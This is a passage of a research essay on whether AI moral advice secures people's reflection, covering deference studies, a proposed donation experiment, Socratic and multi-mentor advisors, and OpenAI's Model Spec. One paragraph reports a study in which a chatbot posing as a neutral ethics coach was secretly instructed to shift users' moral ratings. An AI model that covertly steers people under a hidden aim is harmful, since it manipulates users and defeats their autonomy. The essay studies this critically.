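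Participants had a higher opinion of themselves than of each other. They estimated that only 67% of the others would have given the same answer without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the rest. The researchers analysed only the 767 people, out of 1,851, who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. This is an important weakness, because those who remembered the advice may also have been the ones it influenced most.

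In the experiment with the squirrels, too, most people said that the AI had not affected their answers. They also largely denied that its recommendation alone was a reason to change their minds, although a recommendation without reasons did change some people's answers. Those who read good reasons were more likely to say that the advice had made them rethink, but their answers did not shift significantly more than those of people who read none. They may have only imagined that they had thought harder, or they may have thought harder and, as a result, some of them rejected the advice.

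That second possibility weakens the argument that people were deferring, which assumes that good reasons would persuade people more if they took them seriously. But a person who reflects on advice may find a flaw in it or remember a promise that matters more. If the reasons persuade some people and help others resist the advice, the average may hardly change even though everyone has reflected.

People can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey of their moral opinions and used a conjuring trick to reverse some of the statements after they had responded. When asked to explain their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness.

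The study involved no advisor, and a person would surely notice if someone reversed their decision about half their income. But the study shows that a good explanation for a view is weak evidence of how someone reached it. The cadets who wrote about saving lives or protecting civilians may have reasoned their way to their answers, or followed the assistant and thought of the reasons afterwards.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports another possible sign of this. Among people who followed advice with an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79), although the text was the same. The researchers suggest that people knew ChatGPT had little moral authority and so told themselves that its argument must have convinced them. But people may also have expected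 less of a chatbot and so been more impressed by a decent argument.

People who say they distrust AI may still be influenced by it. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed people justifications for moral and other choices and asked them to guess whether a human or an AI had written each one. People were less likely to agree with justifications they believed an AI had written, whoever the real author was. Yet in the first laptop experiment, participants who thought an AI was advising them rated it less reliable but shifted their answers about as much as those who thought the adviser was human.

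The two results can be reconciled. Garcia and colleagues let people guess the author. People often disagreed with cost-benefit arguments, which they may have expected from a machine, so some may have attributed an argument to an AI because they disliked it. Landes and colleagues told participants who the author was, so their experiment better tests whether the AI label itself makes advice less persuasive.

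Outside the laboratory, people sometimes defer to AI on much more than where to set a slider. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which a user risked adopting false beliefs, making value judgments that were not their own, or acting against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but these were more common when people discussed relationships or their way of life. In some of them, Claude gave a definite moral verdict on another person, or wrote a personal message that the user apparently sent word for word.

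Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so people who hand over a value judgment may not feel that anything is wrong. Still, a transcript records only what someone typed, and a user who sent the chatbot's message unchanged may have thought about it for hours first.

### An experiment that would measure reflection

Existing experiments mostly measure whether people changed their answers, and often allow only two answers. Then someone who becomes much less confident but doesn't switch counts as uninfluenced, while someone who was almost undecided and switches counts as persuaded. Sliders and scales avoid this problem, but they still don't record how people reached their answers.

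The setting is also unusual because participants did not ask for the advice, choose the advisor or have to live with the result. A real user who asks whether to lend their brother money may be more willing to follow the answer because they are stuck. They may also have thought about the loan for weeks already.

An experiment on reflection could begin with real money. Suppose researchers give each participant £10, ask how much of it they ought to donate to a particular charity, and record their reasons. They then show each person one of the following, chosen at random:

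- a neutral summary of the question, with no advice;
- a recommended amount and nothing else;
- a recommended amount with sound reasons, including facts that the participant is unlikely to know;
- a recommended amount with reasons that sound equally good but contain a mistake, such as counting the same children twice.

After participants answer a second time, the researchers reveal that a computer picked the recommended amount at random and ask for a third answer. At that point, only people who have grasped the reasons still have grounds for their second answer, which applies Fileva's point about retracted advice.

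Suppose people start at an average of £2 and rise to £4 whether or not the recommendation came with sound reasons. Existing experiments would end there, and their results would show no effect of reasons. But if those who saw only the recommendation then fall back to £2.50, while those who saw sound reasons fall only to £3.80, the advisor's word accounted for most of the first group's change and little of the second group's. Some people will keep their second answer out of habit or embarrassment, but this should affect both groups, so the difference between them would still be informative.

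Advice with mistaken reasons would test whether people do more than check for nonsense. If they follow it as often as the sound advice, they are not examining it closely enough to catch an ordinary error. The researchers could also record whether each participant looks up the charity's figures before answering. This would help identify people who investigate the advice and then keep their original amount. Other experiments would count them as unaffected.

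A week later, the researchers could present two new cases, one in which the original reason applies and one in which it only appears to. People who understand why the charity deserves more money should be able to tell the cases apart, while people who remember only the recommended amount should not. This ability is close to what Hills means by moral understanding.

The experiment would need about 850 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point advantage for good reasons on a 100-point scale, judging by how much answers varied in the experiment with the squirrels. Landes and colleagues had about 220.

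## Whether an advisor that asks questions secures reflection

If users can accept a recommendation without thinking, one solution is to give them none, as Lara and Deckers propose with their Socratic assistant. They compare it to a midwife, as Socrates compared himself to one, because it helps people form their own judgments.

The user speaks first, by proposing an answer to a moral problem, and also has the final word. In between, the software helps in six ways:

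1. It checks the facts behind the user's judgment and asks for a revision if they are wrong.
2. It points out unclear concepts. Words such as "death", "guilt" and "person" have several meanings, and choosing between them often involves a moral view.
3. It looks for bad reasoning, such as appealing to everyone's happiness in one case and ignoring it in another.
4. It tells the user what the main ethical theories imply, and warns them if their answer is far from common sense or the law.
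5. It monitors the user's body and surroundings, and warns them if they are too tired, hungry or hot to decide well.
6. Once the user has decided, it advises them on how to carry out the decision.

Some early teaching software worked in a similar way. One program presented the real case of Dax Cowart, who suffered severe burns in an accident and wanted doctors to stop treating him. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. The program repeatedly asked them whether the doctors should let him die, then showed them other perspectives that might change their minds.

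### The charity decision as a conversation

A Socratic assistant would have to wait for the charity user to propose an amount instead of telling them to give away half their income. Few people would start by proposing that much.

Suppose the user proposes a tenth. The assistant asks why, and the user says they should do as much good as they can, but that charities waste most of what people give. The assistant shows them evidence that one charity wastes very little, and asks whether this changes their answer. The user replies that a tenth is all they can afford. When the assistant asks what they mean by "afford", the user realises they meant an amount they wouldn't miss. The assistant then asks how that limit fits with doing as much good as they can.

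The user now proposes half. The assistant mentions that most people consider such a large gift optional, and asks why the user disagrees. It points out that it is one in the morning and the user has barely slept. The next day, the user thinks about the cost of their parent's care, decides they owe more to their parent than to strangers, and settles on a fifth. The assistant suggests a monthly transfer on payday.

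This user has corrected a factual belief, clarified a concept and revised a principle. They can also explain why they chose a fifth, which someone who had just pressed "accept" might not be able to do. But the assistant influenced the result without naming an amount, because its early questions all pushed the gift upwards. If it had begun by asking who depends on the user's income, the user might have stayed at a tenth.

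### Whether the questions can be neutral

Lara developed the proposal further in 2021 and called the assistant SocrAI. He emphasises training. Users who answer SocrAI's questions often enough should learn to ask them unprompted and eventually decide well without the software. If this works, SocrAI would pass the test he and Deckers set for auxiliary advisors, which was to imagine the machine breaking down.

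Lara also wants SocrAI to be neutral about values, so its designers would give it standards of good reasoning, such as consistency, precision and accuracy, but no view about what is right. One objection is that this would only make people better at arguing for what they already believe. Lara replies that many popular moral views would fail to meet even these standards. Several incompatible views would meet them, and he welcomes this because people can choose their values more freely when they have real alternatives.

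One of Lara's additions makes the claim of neutrality harder to defend. SocrAI would use virtual reality to show users how a situation looks to the other people involved. Lara considers this neutral because users would only learn what others think and feel, without having to sympathise. But he justifies the addition by saying that morality requires equal consideration of everyone's beliefs and interests. Someone who believes that their parent has a greater claim on them than a stranger does could reply that this is itself a disputed moral view.

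Some of Lara and Deckers' sample questions are also closer to statements. "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" amounts to telling the user that they are wrong. "Do you know that this is not a common value?" puts pressure on anyone with an unusual opinion. Opponents of slavery would often have heard that question in a society that accepted slavery. Lara and Deckers themselves use changing views of slavery to argue that a machine making people's moral decisions would prevent moral progress.

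Lara and Deckers also expect the assistant to be very persuasive, because people trust machines that perform well and feel prouder of decisions they reached themselves. They conclude that "resisting the force of reason will be much more difficult". They suggest giving the software a personality like the user's to increase trust. Lara later rejected this matching because it could make users dependent on the assistant or easier for a malicious designer to manipulate.

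An experiment shows how someone could abuse this persuasive power. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated how immoral an event was on a scale from 1 to 9, then discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" while secretly trying to push low ratings up and high ratings down. To push a rating up, it was to use questions and comparisons to raise considerations such as foreseeable harm, without judging the user. According to the title, these brief conversations had lasting effects.

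A well-designed Socratic assistant would have no hidden target, but users could not easily tell from its questions whether it had one. The researchers also told the chatbot to make people's final ratings more reflective. If it succeeded, these people reflected while under hidden influence. Dworkin thought that autonomy requires reflection free of manipulation, so he would not count the resulting ratings as their own.

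### When a question works like an instruction

In their 2024 paper on moral advisors, Landes and colleagues distinguish authority machines, which give advice for users to follow, from inspiration machines, which give users something to think about. They want developers to build inspiration machines and consider the Socratic assistant a promising example.

But Landes and colleagues also argue that the form of the output is not enough to make a system one or the other. If a diner's app asks whether they are sure they want steak instead of vegan pizza, the diner may take this as an instruction to order the pizza. If the app instead states that steak is the right choice because the diner will enjoy it most, the diner could notice that they have been reasoning that way and begin to doubt it. Landes and colleagues also mention research on professional Go players, who improved by observing AI programs'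 moves, even though those moves were answers and not questions.

The user's stance, meaning whether they treat the output as something to think through, matters as much as the output itself. A user who responds to a charity recommendation by reconsidering utilitarianism is using an auxiliary advisor for inspiration. Another user might treat every question from a Socratic assistant as a correction. Landes and colleagues think the assistant's conversational design avoids this risk, but their point about stance suggests that the design can only reduce it.

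Users also need a reason to take the questions seriously. Landes and colleagues imagine that Sonja, the biologist, is writing another paper. When Rahij asks, as his usual joke, whether she ran the right statistical tests, she laughs and forgets about it. When Billy, who has extensive training in statistics, asks the same thing, she has good reason to check. An inspiration machine has to be more like Billy than Rahij without becoming an authority.

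This is difficult because an expert's question is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the charity user is 70% confident that giving a tenth is enough. Suppose also that the assistant asks "Are you sure?" after 20% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Once it asks, Bayes' rule gives the confidence the user should have in their answer:

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.4

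The user now has good reason to doubt their answer, although they haven't thought of an objection to it. If they increase their gift for this reason alone, they have deferred to the advisor, even though it only asked a question.

A designer could keep the assistant's questions from revealing whether an answer is right by having it ask "Are you sure?" after every answer. The user would then have to look for reasons. But the assistant would be less helpful, because it would not concentrate on the weak points in the user's argument, as a good teacher does. The more precisely it targets mistakes, the more the user can infer from its questions about what to think.

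Users can also respond to a good question without much thought. If the assistant points out that two of their beliefs conflict, they can give up whichever is less convenient. If it keeps asking questions until they propose a larger gift, they may learn to propose one just to end the conversation.

### Several mentors with different views

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, share the aim of improving people's own judgment but think a neutral Socrates is the wrong way to do it. They note that the real Socrates had opinions and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They quote the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who argues that a moral theory is inadequate if any clever adolescent could apply it without knowing what is worthwhile in life. A neutral assistant can find a contradiction in the charity user's beliefs, but it cannot argue that the user overvalues comfort,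 because that would require a view about how to live.

Volkman and Gabriels also doubt that consistency is always an improvement. Someone who believes that killing is wrong may rightly make an exception for self-defence. They direct this point at people who expect consistency to make machines better moral judges, but it also applies to the Socratic assistant's check on logic. When the charity user puts their parent first, they may have discovered a justified exception to their principle. The assistant could allow for this by asking what makes the case different instead of announcing a contradiction.

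Their main objection is that one neutral questioner leaves out how moral progress has happened. People with different outlooks have argued with each other for thousands of years, in conversation and in books. No competent philosopher would give a student a single book and say it covered all of morality.

Volkman and Gabriels therefore propose a collection of AI mentors, each trained in a particular tradition that it would defend. These might include a virtual Socrates, Confucius and Epictetus the Stoic, as well as modern thinkers and rival mentors from the same tradition. The mentors could argue with each other and with the user. The record of these discussions would be like a book that never ends, with the user as co-author and editor. Developers could build the mentors one at a time. Volkman and Gabriels thought in 2023 that existing technology might be enough, and pointed to a version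 of the language model GPT-3 trained on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett often mistook its writing for his.

With such a system, the charity user might hear from a utilitarian about the children they could save, from a Confucian about their duties to their parent, and from a Stoic about why they are so attached to money. The mentors can state their opinions openly, so the user knows what each one is arguing for. Because the mentors disagree, the user cannot defer to all of them at once.

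However, the user can still defer to one mentor. Sartre's young man already knew roughly what his priest would say, and a user who wants to keep their money could likewise choose the mentor most likely to approve. The developer also has to decide which traditions to include and who speaks for them. A user with ten minutes left to claim a matching donation would have no time for the debate.

Volkman and Gabriels accept that their system would make moral improvement harder, and that a discussion might end without an answer. They regard this as an advantage because people become wiser by working through difficult questions. They would assess users as a teacher assesses philosophy students, by how clear, cogent, profound and sensitive their contributions are. They say it is an empirical question whether talking to AI mentors would improve these qualities. They compare the mentors to books, which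 can educate people without being moral agents.

They also reject the hope that AI could lift people above human morality altogether. Here they follow the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who discusses the goddess Calypso's offer to make Odysseus immortal. Nussbaum suggests that immortality would give him a different kind of life, with different aims, rather than a better version of his own.

### Asking people what they want to want

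*Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* (Lara and del Valle, 2026) applies the Socratic method to software that recommends films, music and products. Most of these systems infer what people want from what they click on. But people often wish they wanted something else, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does. Someone who watches romantic comedies every night may wish they cared more about history, and a system that only records their viewing will keep offering them comedies. Asking them to rate each film doesn't help much, because they can only rate the films the system shows them.

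Lara and del Valle propose a system that discusses the preferences behind its recommendations. In their example, a user asks for a film to watch that evening. The system first lists five preferences it has inferred from past choices, such as valuing philosophical films over easy entertainment. The user questions one of them and says they also like action and visual effects. The system adds this to the list, points out that it conflicts with the preference for philosophical films, and asks for a ranking. The user says the philosophical preference matters most and the rest are about equal, and the system then makes its recommendations.

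Such a conversation may involve little reflection. In the example, the user questions only one of the five preferences and settles the conflict in a sentence, without giving a reason. The system also speaks first, whereas Lara and Deckers wanted the user to start. A user may accept a plausible description of their own values as easily as they would accept a recommendation.

Lara and del Valle are more careful about neutrality than Lara was in 2021. They concede that any standard of good deliberation involves some commitment about values. In their system, they assume that people should examine their preferences, consider evidence and confront alternatives, but not that people should end up with any particular preference. The distinction is reasonable, although the order of the questions can still favour one outcome.

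They also explain why meeting opposing views may not be enough, which is a problem for a library of mentors. People often see such views online without reconsidering their own. To benefit, people have to engage with the other side while watching for their own biases. Lara and del Valle's system encourages this by pointing out a conflict and asking the user to resolve it.

The hardest problem Lara and del Valle raise is whether people would put up with regular questioning, particularly when it might lead them away from things they enjoy. They suggest making the questions less intensive or letting users turn them off. Companies that profit from keeping people watching also have little reason to interrupt them. The system can help people deliberate but cannot make them want to, so Lara and del Valle assume that users are already motivated.

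Lara had similarly conceded that SocrAI would appeal only to people who share, to some extent, Socrates's belief that an unexamined life is not worth living. Landes and colleagues add that thinking through moral questions is draining, and that people can be infuriated when someone points out their inconsistencies. So the people most likely to accept recommendations unthinkingly are probably the least likely to choose a Socratic assistant.

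An advisor that asks questions could still help people who want to reflect but, as Kornblith warns, do it badly. By checking their facts and asking about cases they would rather ignore, it could give them more to reflect on than introspection does.

### Evidence on questioning

None of the papers that propose these systems includes an experiment on users, and the most relevant results come from other tasks. *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025) is a plan for testing an AI tutor that uses the Socratic method to help students develop research questions. It cites Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who observe that when an AI system gives bad recommendations, people on average make worse final decisions than they would have made without it. In their own experiment, designs that forced people to think about a recommendation reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. This is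 a reason to make users stop and think instead of only explaining the advice, but it doesn't show that Socratic questions would have the same effect on moral decisions.

The experiment with fraction problems is also encouraging, since people who had asked the AI for hints later did better without it than those who had asked for answers. But participants chose which kind of help to ask for, so the hints may not have caused the difference, and the result may not carry over to moral questions.

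In the study of moral discussions in groups, a contrarian AI teammate made no difference, which is a reason not to assume that every challenge helps. Lara anticipates something like this when he discusses Plato's dialogues. In the early ones, Socrates seems to be exposing people's ignorance, and they often become hostile. In the *Theaetetus*, he presents himself as a midwife with no doctrine of his own, which Lara thinks makes people more cooperative.

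A direct test could randomly assign people to receive a recommendation, a series of questions, or the same amount of time to think alone. Without the third group, researchers could not tell whether people benefited from the questions or from spending longer on the problem. Researchers could then test participants on new cases a week later, as in the proposed experiment with £10 donations.

The researchers could test neutrality at the same time by changing the order of the questions. Suppose the assistant asks some people about their dependants first and others about children abroad first. If the first group decides to give 12% of its income on average and the second 20%, the order has influenced their decisions even though the assistant recommended nothing.

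### What AI companies ask of their models

General chatbots can ask questions, give verdicts or do both, and their developers influence which they do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision in October 2026 and explained that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version is organised around five values, including human agency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves.

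In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage about people who might regret what they ask for. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user would respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. If someone is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can mention that they might regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide "as a decision the user has already made".

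OpenAI thus asks its models to encourage reflection, but not to substitute a guess about what the user would endorse. If the charity user asks ChatGPT to help them give away half their income, it could ask whether they have considered their parent's care. It should not quietly change the amount to a fifth because it predicts they would prefer that on reflection. Like the Socratic assistant, this approach leaves the decision to the user, but the passage does not forbid the model from giving its own opinion.

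Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec, which relies on principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. This difference alone does not determine how either model should advise the charity user. A person of good character might tell a friend plainly that they are giving too little, or ask what is holding them back.

OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* also warns that having models choose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But a model that encourages reflection still has to make some moral judgments, because it must decide which requests deserve a second thought. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. Most people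 would agree that an angry email deserves a pause, but it is less obvious whether a very generous gift or a very small one does. If a chatbot asks "Are you sure?" when someone wants to give away half their income, but never when they want to give nothing, it treats keeping the money as needing no defence.
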